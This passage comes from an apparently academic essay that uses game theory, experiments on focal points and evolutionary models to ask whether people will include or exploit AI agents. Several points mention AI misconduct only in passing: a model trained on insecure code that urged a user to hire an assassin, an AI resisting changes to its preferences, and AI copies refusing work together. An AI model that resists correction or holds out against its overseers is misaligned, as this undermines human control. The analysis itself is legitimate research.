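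In the worked example, g is −1.9 when the AI produces 7 on any terms. Suppose a developer also removes the AI's cost of working, so it will work for nothing. Ann then keeps all 7, compared with 4 under secure terms, and g falls to −3. Ben's cooperation is worth only 2 a round to her, so he can't make her include the AI, however patient she is. With ten people ready to shun exploiters, inclusion could last at a δ of about 0.575. But inclusion would depend entirely on this enforcement, since nobody would otherwise have a selfish reason for it.

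An AI that doesn't mind working gets exactly its minmax payoff when it works unpaid. An AI that wants to serve gets more than that, so its unpaid work doesn't count as exploitation in the sense used here. Philosophers disagree about whether building such an AI would be acceptable. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues on grounds of autonomy against designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants.

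Developers may not have enough control to build such an AI reliably. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. Arbel and colleagues think an AI's goals emerge from its training data, rewards and instructions in ways nobody can fully predict. An AI might also resist later attempts to change its preferences. The argument therefore works best for systems whose preferences developers can check, and present methods don't allow this.

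Commercial incentives also conflict. A user gains from an AI that accepts poor terms, but a firm selling the AI's work would want it to bargain hard. As Hadfield and Koh note, people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. If two firms each build an agent that won't accept less than 6 out of 10, the agents will never agree, and both firms will lose. Firms could therefore build AI agents that readily withhold cooperation, but the agents would do so for the firms' benefit.

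### Whose exclusion is at issue

The firms and users behind AI agents are players. They keep records, have legal identities, expect future business and can refuse to deal. When Ann cheats a company's agent, the company can respond even if the agent has no preferences or memory, so the folk theorem applies to Ann and the company.

But an arrangement can include the company without including its AI. If Ann pays the company a secure wage of 3 for the AI's work, the company is treated fairly, but the AI may still get nothing. Whether the AI is excluded then depends on what the company does with the money.

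The two forms of exclusion therefore face different opposition. If people refused to deal with AI agents, the owners would lose business and have a strong reason to fight back. If owners keep everything their agents earn, no other person necessarily loses, so the agents have no such allies. The owners' power makes a refusal to deal with AI less likely, but does little to prevent owners from exploiting their agents.

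Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean that the law can connect an AI's actions to an accountable person, and "thick" identity to mean that it can distinguish the AI agents themselves by their goals. Thin identity is enough to make the owners answerable, but Arbel and colleagues don't think this will always prevent harm. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for a murder committed by an employee but couldn't punish the employee. Wal-Mart may have had no way to know of the plan, but the employee could have decided not to carry it out. They argue that as people supervise AI agents less, the law will need to give the agents their own incentives. That would be a practical reason to treat AI systems as players even if they have no feelings.

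### Cooperation without repetition

Software can also make some of the usual conditions unnecessary. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for an equilibrium in games where each player submits a computer program to act for them and the programs can read each other's code. One such program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Ann and Ben both submit it, they get 3 each. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

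Program equilibrium also has a folk theorem, and it also allows unfair divisions. Suppose Ann's program defects on Ben's 60% of the time, and Ben's program always cooperates with it. Ann then averages 4.2 and Ben 1.2, as in the five-round cycle described earlier. Both programs defect against any other program, so neither player can do better by submitting a different one. Ben accepts this treatment however impatient he is, whereas in the repeated game he needed a δ of about 0.95.

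This method is fragile because one extra space in the code can make two programs defect on each other. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study an approach that relies on behaviour instead of code. Before two AI agents act, a device shows them, with probability p, a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated agents may first see a simulation of their own, with the same probability, and so on until the chain ends. Only the real agents' choices affect payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

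Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. An agent about to act has a probability of 1 − p of being real, in which case defecting gains it 2. If it is in a simulation, the agents watching will defect because of what it did, and it will get 1 instead of 3 in the real game. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

2(1 − p) ≤ 2p,

or when p is at least 1/2. This is the same as the threshold for δ in the ordinary repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games are equivalent in general, with the deepest simulation corresponding to the first round and reality to the last.

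All the equilibria of the repeated game, including mutual defection and exploitation, are therefore also equilibria here, although the agents play only once. The agents still need payoffs and the ability to defect, but they don't need to remember each other or expect to meet again.

Kovarik and colleagues think players would normally agree to use such a device only if everyone gained from it. This condition protects a player who is free to decline, but an AI's owner might decide for it. The device also works only if all the players can be simulated, so it suits dealings between AI agents better than those between an AI and a person. The device could help AI agents cooperate on behalf of their owners without improving how those owners treat them.

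### AI as a visible commitment

A person can also use an AI to make a believable promise. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026), people meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once, through AI agents. Before playing, each person chooses either an unrestricted AI or a "moral" one that can only cooperate, and sees the other's choice. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but can't tell who else does.

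With the usual payoffs and an extra benefit of 3 from mutual cooperation, conditional cooperators can cooperate without AI only if they make up at least half the population. Some of them will start using moral AI once they make up more than one sixth. If nobody else uses it, a user who meets another conditional cooperator gets 6 instead of 1, because both cooperate instead of defecting. A user who meets a selfish person gets 0 instead of 1. If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, adopting the AI raises the user's expected payoff when 5x > 1 − x, or x > 1/6.

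But selfish people can then exploit anyone whose AI cannot defect. When x is 30%, about 53% of conditional cooperators use moral AI. Without counting the extra benefit, selfish people get an average payoff of 1.64 and conditional cooperators about 1.10. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher material payoffs becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth and use of moral AI falls to zero.

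The decline can stop if people have a right to refuse an interaction. In one equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, so both types get a payoff of 3. Equilibria in which selfish people do better are also possible.

The AI in this model is a tool for binding its user and gains nothing itself. A similar tool could bind people to include AI systems or to exclude them. For example, Ben could use an agent that automatically shuns includers, which would make it harder for Ann to talk him into forgiving her. If exploitation is profitable, people who bind themselves to treat AI fairly may lose out to exploiters unless they can refuse to deal with them.

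### Granting personhood in parts

If an AI meets only some of the conditions for being a player, people could still give it some of the rights and duties of a person. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that an entity owes others and that others owe it. Societies already divide property rights this way, as when someone may use land but not sell it. An AI could similarly have the power to make contracts without having a vote, and courts could penalise it without first deciding whether it is conscious.

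Leibo and colleagues give two examples from existing law. Courts can seize a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused, which is useful when its owners are far away or hard to identify. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognise its place in the lives of local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor and have a duty to care for it. The ship's status mainly makes it answerable to others, while the river's mainly gives people duties towards it. An AI that earned enough to pay for its own servers and outlived its owner might need a status like the ship's.

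Any such status requires what Leibo and colleagues call addressability, a stable name or registration that lets others find the entity and hold it to its obligations. Registration would help give an AI a lasting identity. Assets that a court could seize would give it something to lose, and enforceable contracts would let it work for a wage without relying on the employer's goodwill.

People could therefore grant only the parts that benefit them. If courts could fine an AI but would not enforce its contracts, people would find it safer to deal with, and it might still work for 1.1 a round. Even an AI with the right to enforce contracts would not be included if its owner could take everything it earned.

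## How salience, precedent and law select an arrangement

In the worked example, patient people can often sustain either exclusion or inclusion, so which one results depends on what they expect of each other. The case for lasting exclusion assumes they will expect each other to draw a line between humans and AI. They might instead expect the line to fall elsewhere, for instance between those who can make binding contracts and those who can't.

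### Options that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on without end. They may still meet if one place seems obvious to both. Schelling calls such a place a focal point, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out.

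Schelling tried similar puzzles on an informal sample of people. When 42 of them had to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, 36 chose heads. When asked where and when they would meet someone in New York without prior arrangement, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. They lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station.

A focal point also needs to be unique. Schelling gave 15 people a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

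Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested the idea more carefully. They compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who had to match a partner's answer, and the second group's answers clustered much more. People trying to match look for the answer that others will be looking for, rather than just reporting their own favourites.

The philosopher David Lewis extended Schelling's idea to lasting social rules in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, though they would follow a different one if others did. Precedent is a common source of these expectations. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to expect the original caller to call back. It would have worked equally well for the other person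 to call back, but once people had followed the first rule a few times, it was the obvious thing to do.

Lewis's definition of convention also requires the parties to want each other to conform. An exploited AI would be glad if Ann stopped conforming, so exclusion could be a convention among people but not between people and AI.

### When interests conflict

People may settle on a focal point even when it favours one of them. In another of Schelling's puzzles, three players were each assigned one of the letters A, B and C, and all had to write the three letters in the same order. If they succeeded, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players chose alphabetical order. The C players who did so accepted the smallest prize because they had no better way to match the others.

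But a conflict of interest can make a label much less effective at coordinating choices. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs to choose between options labelled X and Y. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) summarise the results in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. When both options paid both players $5, 76% chose X, giving two random players a 64% chance of matching. When each option paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, only 52% chose X and the chance of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

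The players' roles can also act as a cue. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and others in which two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, and each player did better under a different one. Pairs reached the row player's preferred outcome in 19% of cases when both chose at the same time, and in 62% when the row player chose first, even though the other player couldn't see the choice. People usually set the terms when they deal with AI systems, which may lead both sides to expect terms that favour people.

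The players who chose between X and Y had no earlier rounds to learn from. People in a society have time to develop expectations, and labels can affect their choices much more when they see what others have done.

### How arbitrary colours produced unequal roles

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, studied this with 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney. In the game, each player either insisted on a large share of a gain or yielded. In a second version, players could also cooperate. The table describes the options in words, but the players saw only numbers. The row player's payoff is listed first.

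| | Other insists | Other yields | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | −2, −2 | 2, 0 | 4, −1 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −1, 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Without the third option, insisting is the better choice only if the other player insists less than a third of the time. Suppose that half the players are red and half blue, and that by chance blue players insist slightly less often than that when they meet red ones. Red players then gain by insisting more, which gives blue players more reason to yield. Eventually, red always insists and blue always yields when they meet. The colours have no effect on the payoffs, but they let players tell who will insist and who will yield.

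In 24 of the 32 sessions, players drew a red or blue card and could see each opponent's colour. They played 32 rounds of each version against changing opponents, and the computer showed them how each colour was behaving. In 16 of these sessions, the game without cooperation came first. One colour became dominant in 15 of those 16, after about 16 rounds on average. Blue became dominant in nine sessions and red in six.

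The same colour stayed ahead in all 15 sessions after the cooperative option appeared. In the last 11 rounds, the advantaged player insisted and the other yielded in 81% of meetings between colours. But disadvantaged players cooperated in 90% of their meetings with each other, while advantaged players did so in 4% of theirs. This difference in cooperation nearly closed the gap in earnings. Averaged over the second game, advantaged players made 77 Australian cents a round and disadvantaged players 70.5.

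Standard game theory doesn't explain why the disadvantaged players cooperated, since each could have got 4 instead of 3 by insisting. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that the players' earlier treatment changed what they felt entitled to or gave them a sense of belonging to a group. If AI systems reacted similarly, excluding all of them might make them more likely to cooperate with each other.

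In the other eight colour sessions, players could cooperate from the start, and only one session developed unequal roles in that first game. When the option to cooperate was then removed, unequal roles appeared in four sessions. So the terms on which people first deal with AI systems may have a lasting influence.

The experiment shows that a label can create unequal treatment without any difference in ability or power. People and AI systems differ in both, which could reinforce the division between them or suggest other divisions. The experiment also gave participants of both colours the same choices, whereas an AI's owner might not let it insist on anything.

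### Discrimination without prejudice

A label can also matter because a person's work depends on how others treat them. *Discrimination as Focal Point* (Basu 2017) gives the example of a worker who looks after a lawn and also needs a loan. The loan would let the worker buy fertiliser and do a better job, and the gardening contract would make the worker more likely to repay the loan. The employer and the lender therefore both do better if they choose the same person.

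Suppose there are two white and two black workers, all equally able. Two employers each choose one worker at random, and each employer gets 2 if they choose the same worker and 1 if they don't. If both ignore race, they choose the same worker a quarter of the time and average 1.25 each. If both choose only from the white workers, they choose the same one half the time and average 1.5. If one chooses only from the white workers and the other only from the black workers, they never choose the same one and get 1 each.

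There are three equilibria: both employers ignore race, both favour white workers, or both favour black workers. The equilibrium in which both ignore race is fragile, because either employer loses nothing by switching to favour white workers, and the other then gains by doing the same.

Basu uses this to reinterpret an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with typically white names got more calls, an advantage equivalent to eight extra years of experience. The experiment can't show whether employers were prejudiced themselves or expected customers and colleagues to work better with a white employee.

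This argument could apply to AI systems even if nobody dislikes them or shuns people who deal with them. An AI that works for Ann on secure terms may need a bank to hold its wages and an insurer to cover its mistakes. Suppose Ann and a bank each decide whether to set up their business for human or AI contractors. Each gets 2 if both choose humans, 3 if both choose AI systems and 1 if they choose differently. If both currently choose humans, neither gains by switching alone, even though both would be better off if they switched together.

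Competition doesn't solve this problem, because a firm that switches first loses money. A large company that could provide its own banking and insurance might be able to switch, though, and others could then follow. Basu's model is also much less relevant to AI systems that work through their owners' accounts, since banks and suppliers already deal with the owners. The model best explains why people might not deal with AI systems that trade on their own behalf.

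### Law as a focal point

In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), Basu applies the idea of focal points to law in general. A new law is only words on paper, and the police and judges who enforce it are themselves players, as Binmore also says. For Basu, a law works by changing what people expect of each other, including officials. It can therefore lead a society only to an outcome that was already an equilibrium without it.

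The legal scholar Richard McAdams makes a related argument in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), though he also thinks sanctions matter. If traffic lights fail and a bystander starts directing cars, drivers may obey even though the bystander can't punish them. Each driver expects the others to follow the bystander's signals and wants to avoid a crash.

One of Schelling's puzzles gives this some support. Two people had to claim shares of $16 that one had lost and the other had found, and they would get nothing if their claims totaled more than that. A mediator with no power over them suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 people who tried the puzzle followed the suggestion.

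Salib and Goldstein consider two reasons for thinking that law would have little effect on relations between people and AI. Realists in international relations argue that states obey international law only when it suits them, because no world government enforces it. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities often settle disputes through informal norms. An extreme version of Ellickson's view would imply that AI systems will get contract rights anyway if those rights are valuable enough.

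Salib and Goldstein reply to the realists that AI companies, their users and the police all live under domestic law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law, even if the judge thinks enforcing it would benefit society. They also point out that Ellickson's argument applies to small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. An economy with advanced AI would be large and complex, and many of its members would be strangers.

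Even if law couldn't change anyone's payoffs, they think it could help people and AI systems expect peace from each other. Peace and mutual attack are both equilibria in their model of repeated trade. If an AI had to be at least 67% sure that people would be peaceful before it chose trade, a law that raised its estimate from 60% to 70% would change its best choice from attack to trade. Each successful small contract would then build more trust.

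Salib and Goldstein add that two standard criteria for choosing between equilibria favour peace in their model. One picks the equilibrium that is better for everyone. The other, risk dominance, picks the action that does better when the other side is equally likely to choose either action. But with their payoffs for attack, peace meets the second criterion only if trade is worth more than 6000. Law is therefore most useful when the gains from trade are modest, because peace then depends more on what each side expects the other to do.

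Law can equally be a focal point for exclusion. Salib and Goldstein expect that if the law treats AI systems as property, people will keep treating them that way, at least for some time. But a law can't produce every outcome. In the two-person example, if an exploited AI produces more than 7.1, Ann and Ben's threats alone can't sustain inclusion. A law could change that only if officials had their own reasons to enforce it.

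### Where else people might draw the line

Schelling thinks people can defend a difference in kind more easily than a difference in degree. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there. If the negotiator retreats to 49%, the other side will expect further concessions, because nothing distinguishes 49% from 48%.

The line between humans and AI marks a difference in kind. It is familiar and easy to describe, and people have long had moral rules for dealing with other humans. The line is less reliable where people can't see whom they are dealing with, as in online trade, or where a person and several AI systems share the work.

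Capability is a matter of degree. If people included only AI systems that could work unaided for a week, someone would ask why six days wasn't enough, and every new model would change which systems qualified. A capability line would probably need an official test that everyone recognised.

People could instead reward each party's contribution. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, which Isoni and colleagues describe, two players pooled their cards to make a set of four aces worth £10 and then had to agree on how to divide the money. When each had supplied two aces, 95% asked for £5. Among players who had supplied three, only 12% asked for the proportional share of £7.50, while 24% asked for £6 and 52% for £5. Contribution affected what people asked for, but less than the appeal of an equal split did.

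It isn't obvious what people would divide equally, so an equal split might not favour AI systems. In experiments by Alvin Roth and others, pairs of people divided the chances of winning two different prizes. They usually split the chances equally when each knew only their own prize, but often equalised their expected winnings when both knew both prizes. Few people could say what a payment is worth to an AI, so they might not think of sharing equally with it at all.

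The ability to make binding contracts is a more promising rival. Either a court will enforce an AI's contracts or it won't, and corporations are a precedent for contracts with nonhuman parties. But this line depends on law, so people are unlikely to settle on it before courts or legislatures act. It could also coexist with the line between humans and AI. People might reliably pay an AI what they agreed to pay but help only other humans in an emergency.

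How people describe a problem can affect which arrangement stands out. Schelling posed a problem in which two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree, without talking, on how to share a $25 tax. Twelve of 16 respondents chose shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. Likewise, people might think of owners and property when they debate "AI tools", but of wages and contracts when they debate "AI workers".

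The line between humans and AI currently seems the most likely default, because people can use it without waiting for a new test or law. This judgement depends on what stands out now, and a few prominent court cases could change that.

### When developers choose different rules

Separately built AI agents face the same problem when they deal with each other. Two developers may both want fair agents but teach them different rules. Suppose two agents can share a gain of 10. One has learned to split gains equally and asks for 5, while the other has learned to split them by contribution and asks for 7. Their demands add up to 12, so they fail to agree, though each would do well with copies of itself.

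In a repeated game, the agents could lose more than one deal, because each may punish the other's demand as a violation and then treat the other's punishment as a further violation. Each agent is following an equilibrium strategy, but from a different equilibrium, so testing either one alone or against copies of itself wouldn't reveal the problem.

Agents can also disagree about the facts. One may threaten another, expecting it to believe the threat and give in. If the second agent thinks the threat is probably a bluff, it will refuse, and the first may then carry out the threat, harming them both.

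Unlike Schelling's separated couple, the developers can talk before they release their agents. They could agree on a rule for dividing gains, or at least on a procedure for settling important disputes. But they may prefer different rules, as their agents do, because each rule favours somebody. A legal default could help by giving them a rule that neither had proposed.

They would also need to agree on whom the rule covers. One developer's agents might treat any AI that keeps its promises as a partner, while another's might deal fairly only with agents that represent a person or company. An AI trading on its own account would then get secure terms from some agents but not others. People could continue to exclude AIs even as some AI agents included one another.

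### How to find out which line people expect

Which arrangement people settle on depends on how they expect others to behave. A survey asking how they think AI systems should be treated would not measure this. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis had players predict their opponents' choices and rewarded correct predictions with a better chance of winning a prize. Researchers could similarly pay people for correctly predicting whether others would cooperate with someone who had given an AI secure terms.

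Researchers could vary one feature of the AI at a time. If people predicted the same reaction however capable the AI was, and whether or not it had an enforceable contract, they would be drawing the line between humans and AI. If their predictions changed sharply when the AI had a contract, the contract would be the better candidate for where they draw the line. If their predictions changed gradually as the AI became more capable, that would suggest no clear line existed yet.

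Researchers could test Basu's explanation by sending firms identical business offers from human and AI contractors, and telling some of the firms that their bank and main suppliers already deal with such AI systems. If this made firms much more willing to accept the AI's offer, refusals would come largely from what firms expect others to do. If it made no difference, dislike or distrust of AI would be a more likely explanation.

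## How long an established arrangement lasts

Path dependence means that a society's arrangements depend on its history, not only on what would now suit its members best. The economist Brian Arthur described a technological version called lock-in. Hila (2026) summarises the reasoning in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. An inferior product that most people already use can be worth more to the next buyer than a better rival, because users have learned it, its value rises with the number of users, and large-scale production makes it cheaper. If exclusion works similarly, an early habit of excluding AI systems could outlast the reasons for it.

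### How the starting point decides the outcome

This example uses the case in which an exploited AI produces 4, but replaces Ann and Ben with a large population. In every round, each person deals with the AI and meets one other person at random. Two includers cooperate with each other, and so do two excluders, but an includer and an excluder defect on each other. The table gives a person's total payoff for the round.

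| | Other person includes AI | Other person excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Include AI | 7 | 5 |
| Exclude AI | 3.9 | 5.9 |

If a share x of people include AI, includers average 5 + 2x and excluders average 5.9 − 2x. Includers therefore do better once x is above 22.5%, or in general above (1 − g/L)/2. A rare cluster of includers must have 45% of its meetings within the cluster to match excluders. The threshold here is half that because excluders now also lose cooperation whenever they meet an includer.

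Suppose people always choose whatever would have given them the highest payoff in the previous round. After one round, a population that started with 20% includers has none, while one that started with 25% has only includers. After that, nobody has a reason to change. Two societies with the same technology and the same payoffs could differ permanently because one started with slightly more includers.

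### What occasional mistakes do in the very long run

An established arrangement need not be permanent if people sometimes make mistakes or experiment. In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced a way to work out what happens in that case. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied this approach to a finite population whose members keep randomly departing from their best choice. Usually a few people depart and then return to the common practice. Very occasionally, enough depart at once to pass the tipping point, and everyone else switches too.

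An arrangement is stochastically stable if it prevails almost all the time in the long run when such mistakes are rare. We can identify it by comparing how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to end each arrangement. In a population of 100, exclusion ends if 23 people include AI by mistake, and inclusion ends if 78 people exclude AI by mistake. If each person independently has a 5% chance of making a mistake, the chance of 23 or more mistakes in a given round is about 7 in 10 billion, while the chance of 78 or more is about 1 in 10^80. The population will therefore include AI nearly all the time in the long run.

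The theory predicts inclusion whenever g is positive, because the tipping share is then below one half. If everyone meets ten people a round instead of one, the tipping share rises to 47.25%, so the theory still predicts inclusion. But if an exploited AI produces 7, g is −1.9 and the tipping share is 97.5%. Inclusion then ends if three or more people out of 100 exploit by mistake, and with a 5% error rate at least three would do so in 88% of rounds.

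### How long the wait could be

Even when the theory predicts inclusion, it could take an extremely long time to arrive. If the chance of enough simultaneous mistakes to change the arrangement is 7 in 10 billion per round, the average wait is about 1.5 billion rounds, or four million years at one round a day. At the same error rate, the average wait is more than 10^80 rounds in a population of 1,000, but about 87 rounds in a group of ten, where three simultaneous mistakes are enough.

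These figures assume that anyone who departs goes back to excluding AI in the next round. If each of them instead signed a five-round contract with the AI, about a fifth of the population would be including AI at any time, and chance variation would soon take the share past 22.5%. Exclusion is much easier to end if people who try dealing fairly with AI have to continue for a while.

Unequal arrangements can also take hold quickly and then persist. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated a population whose members meet in random pairs to divide a pie. Each demands 30%, 50% or 70%. Both get what they demand if the total is no more than 100%, and otherwise neither gets anything. Agents remember what past opponents demanded and usually choose the best response to those demands, but sometimes they choose at random. Half the agents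 are light and half are dark. Colour doesn't affect ability, but agents remember how opponents of each colour behaved.

With 100 agents, memories of 20 meetings and a 20% chance of choosing at random, different starting points led to very different societies. In one run, nearly everyone was sharing equally after 150 periods. In another, agents of the same colour shared equally after 225 periods, but dark agents took 70% of the pie when they met light ones. In a third, dark agents dominated light ones and shared equally among themselves, while light agents could not agree on a division even with each other. In the Sydney experiment, by contrast, the disadvantaged players were the ones who learned to cooperate.

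The payoffs explain why the 70/30 split persists. A light agent who demands 30 is sure to get it. Demanding 50 is better only if more than 12 of the last 20 dark opponents demanded 50 or less. Dark agents would change sooner, because demanding 70 stops being their best choice once 6 of their last 20 light opponents have demanded 50. But few light agents demand 50, because they get nothing from a meeting in which the dark agent demands 70.

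Equal sharing is still stochastically stable in this model if memories are long enough, the population is large relative to memory length and mistakes are rare. Axtell and colleagues found that the time needed to reach equal sharing grows exponentially with both memory and population size. In a version without colours, ten agents with memories of 13 meetings and a 10% chance of choosing at random took over 100,000 periods on average to get from constant conflict to equal sharing. Even with ten agents of each colour, moves away from the class system were so rare that they did not try to measure how long one would take.

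One drawback of giving AI systems long memories is that a long record of people insisting on low wages would teach an AI to expect low wages, and it would take many better offers to change that expectation.

### Neighbours who change together

Most people deal repeatedly with a limited circle, which can make an established arrangement give way much sooner. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compares ways of matching players. History largely determines what people do in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, but experimentation may determine it instead when people interact with small sets of neighbours.

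Suppose the 100 people are arranged in a circle and each deals only with their two neighbours. If two people next to each other include AI by mistake in the same round, half of each one's meetings are with someone who includes AI. That is well above the 22.5% threshold, so both keep including AI. Their other neighbours also meet an includer half the time, so they join in. The block grows by two people a round and covers the whole circle in about 49 rounds. With a 5% error rate, two neighbours make the mistake together somewhere in the circle in about 21% of rounds. At one round a day, exclusion would last about two months instead of four million years.

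The result also holds when people have more than two neighbours. Someone at the edge of a long enough block of includers always has half their neighbours in it, and half is enough whenever g is positive. With more neighbours, though, a larger block has to form by chance before it can spread. If g is negative, exploitation spreads from block to block in the same way.

Small towns and specialised trades may be somewhat like the circle. A company that sells to strangers across the world is much closer to random matching, especially if distant customers can find out how it treats AI systems and shun it.

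### Deliberate departures

People who challenge an unequal custom usually do so on purpose. *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010) therefore assumes that people depart from a custom only in ways that would benefit them if enough others did the same, such as refusing to work at the usual wage.

Suppose many people deal with many AI systems, and the customary wage could be either 1.1 or 2.5. A deal goes ahead only if both sides insist on the same wage. At 1.1, a person gets 2.9 and an AI gets 0.1, while at 2.5 they get 1.5 each. If the custom is 1.1 and mistakes are random, the standard theory predicts that people will end the custom by accident, even though they benefit from it, because very few mistakes are needed. An AI gets so little at 1.1 that it does better to insist on 2.5 once just over 6% of people offer that much.

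If departures from the low wage are deliberate, only the AI systems have a reason to make them. People are then better off conceding only when about 66% of the AI systems hold out for 2.5 at the same time. This seems a more realistic account of how such a custom would end, but it also implies that the custom is harder to end.

A large group can find it harder than a small one to overturn a custom it dislikes. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) shows that an unequal and inefficient custom can be the stochastically stable one if the disadvantaged group is much larger than the advantaged one. This is because 66% of a small group will refuse together by chance more often than 66% of a large group. In the wage example, people could bring back the wage of 1.1 only if about 94% of them insisted on it at once. If each person and each AI is equally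 likely to rebel against a custom it dislikes, the low wage is stochastically stable once AI systems outnumber people by more than about 1.4 to 1.

Hwang and colleagues find the same when the disadvantaged deal mostly with a local circle and the advantaged deal more widely. AI agents that work for one company and cannot communicate with agents elsewhere would be in that position.

These calculations treat every refusal as independent, which may be wrong for AI. If thousands of copies of a model respond alike, they could all refuse on the same day, and their large number would no longer make a joint refusal unlikely. But a developer could also retrain them all at once.

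Experiments support the idea that departures are often deliberate. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which people failed to choose their best reply 2.25% of the time when it was also their preferred option, and 20.85% of the time when it wasn't. The experiments in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* also suggest that departures depend on payoffs and have an intentional bias.

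How long an arrangement lasts matters when excluding AI leaves people worse off. Everyone in the population of 100 would prefer the payoff of 7 a round they could get if they all included AI. The wait for that change falls very quickly as people become more willing to try including AI.

| Chance that each person departs from exclusion in a round | Average wait until at least 23 of 100 do so together |
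|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 billion rounds |
| 10% | 8,800 rounds |
| 20.85% | 3 rounds |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Participants in a laboratory game risk only a small amount of money by departing from the arrangement, whereas someone who openly includes AI could lose customers or friends.

### Why the prediction depends on the kind of mistake

Bergin and Lipman (1996) object to this whole method of prediction in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. They prove that if the rate of mistakes can vary between situations, any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes can be supported by some choice of small mistake rates. The theory's precise predictions therefore depend on assuming that people are about equally likely to make mistakes under every arrangement.

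In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first option and 6 each if both choose the second. A player who chooses the first alone gets 0, and one who chooses the second alone gets 4. The standard theory predicts the second option, because a large population abandons it only if about 60% of people make mistakes, while it abandons the first if about 40% do. But people who already earn 8, the most anyone can get in the game, have little reason to experiment. If the error rate is ε when most people choose the second option and ε^a when most choose the first, the prediction switches to the first option when a is above 1.5. If ε is 5%, this requires people who earn 8 to make mistakes less than about 1.1% of the time.

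The prediction of inclusion is harder to reverse in the example with one human meeting a round than in the one with ten. With one meeting, if people depart from inclusion 5% of the time, the prediction reverses only if they depart from exclusion less than about once in 30,000 rounds. People earn less under exclusion and so have more reason to experiment, though harsh shunning could make them very careful. With ten meetings, the prediction reverses if they depart from exclusion less than about 3.5% of the time. Stochastic stability is therefore a weak reason to expect inclusion in societies whose members depend heavily on one another.

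### How large a committed minority has to be

A minority that refuses to follow a custom can change it without waiting for many people to depart from it by chance. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues published an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups. Software repeatedly paired people and showed both of them the same picture of a face. The pair earned money if they gave it the same name and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on a different one. The confederates failed when they made up less than 25% of the group, but at about that share they could convert most of the others. In one trial, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

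Neither name was better than the other, so someone who knew what everybody was doing would have switched only once half the group used the new one. A smaller share was probably enough because people judged by their own recent meetings. Some happened to meet confederates several times in a row and switched, which gave others more reason to switch. By the same reasoning, committed includers might be able to tip the example population while making up less than 22.5% of it. But nobody in the experiment had an interest in keeping the old name or shunned people for using the new one.

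Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a similar naming game, typically in groups of 24 agents that chose from ten names and saw only their own recent results. The groups settled on shared names without central direction, and sometimes favoured particular names even when the model showed no preference on its own. Committed minorities could overturn an established name, but the size they needed varied widely with the model and the name. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these sizes may not apply to current ones. Still, AI agents could form conventions about whom to deal with, and a minority too small to change a human group's conventions might be enough to change theirs.

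### How footbinding ended

Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and then largely disappeared in a single generation. Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) explains both by treating the practice as a convention.

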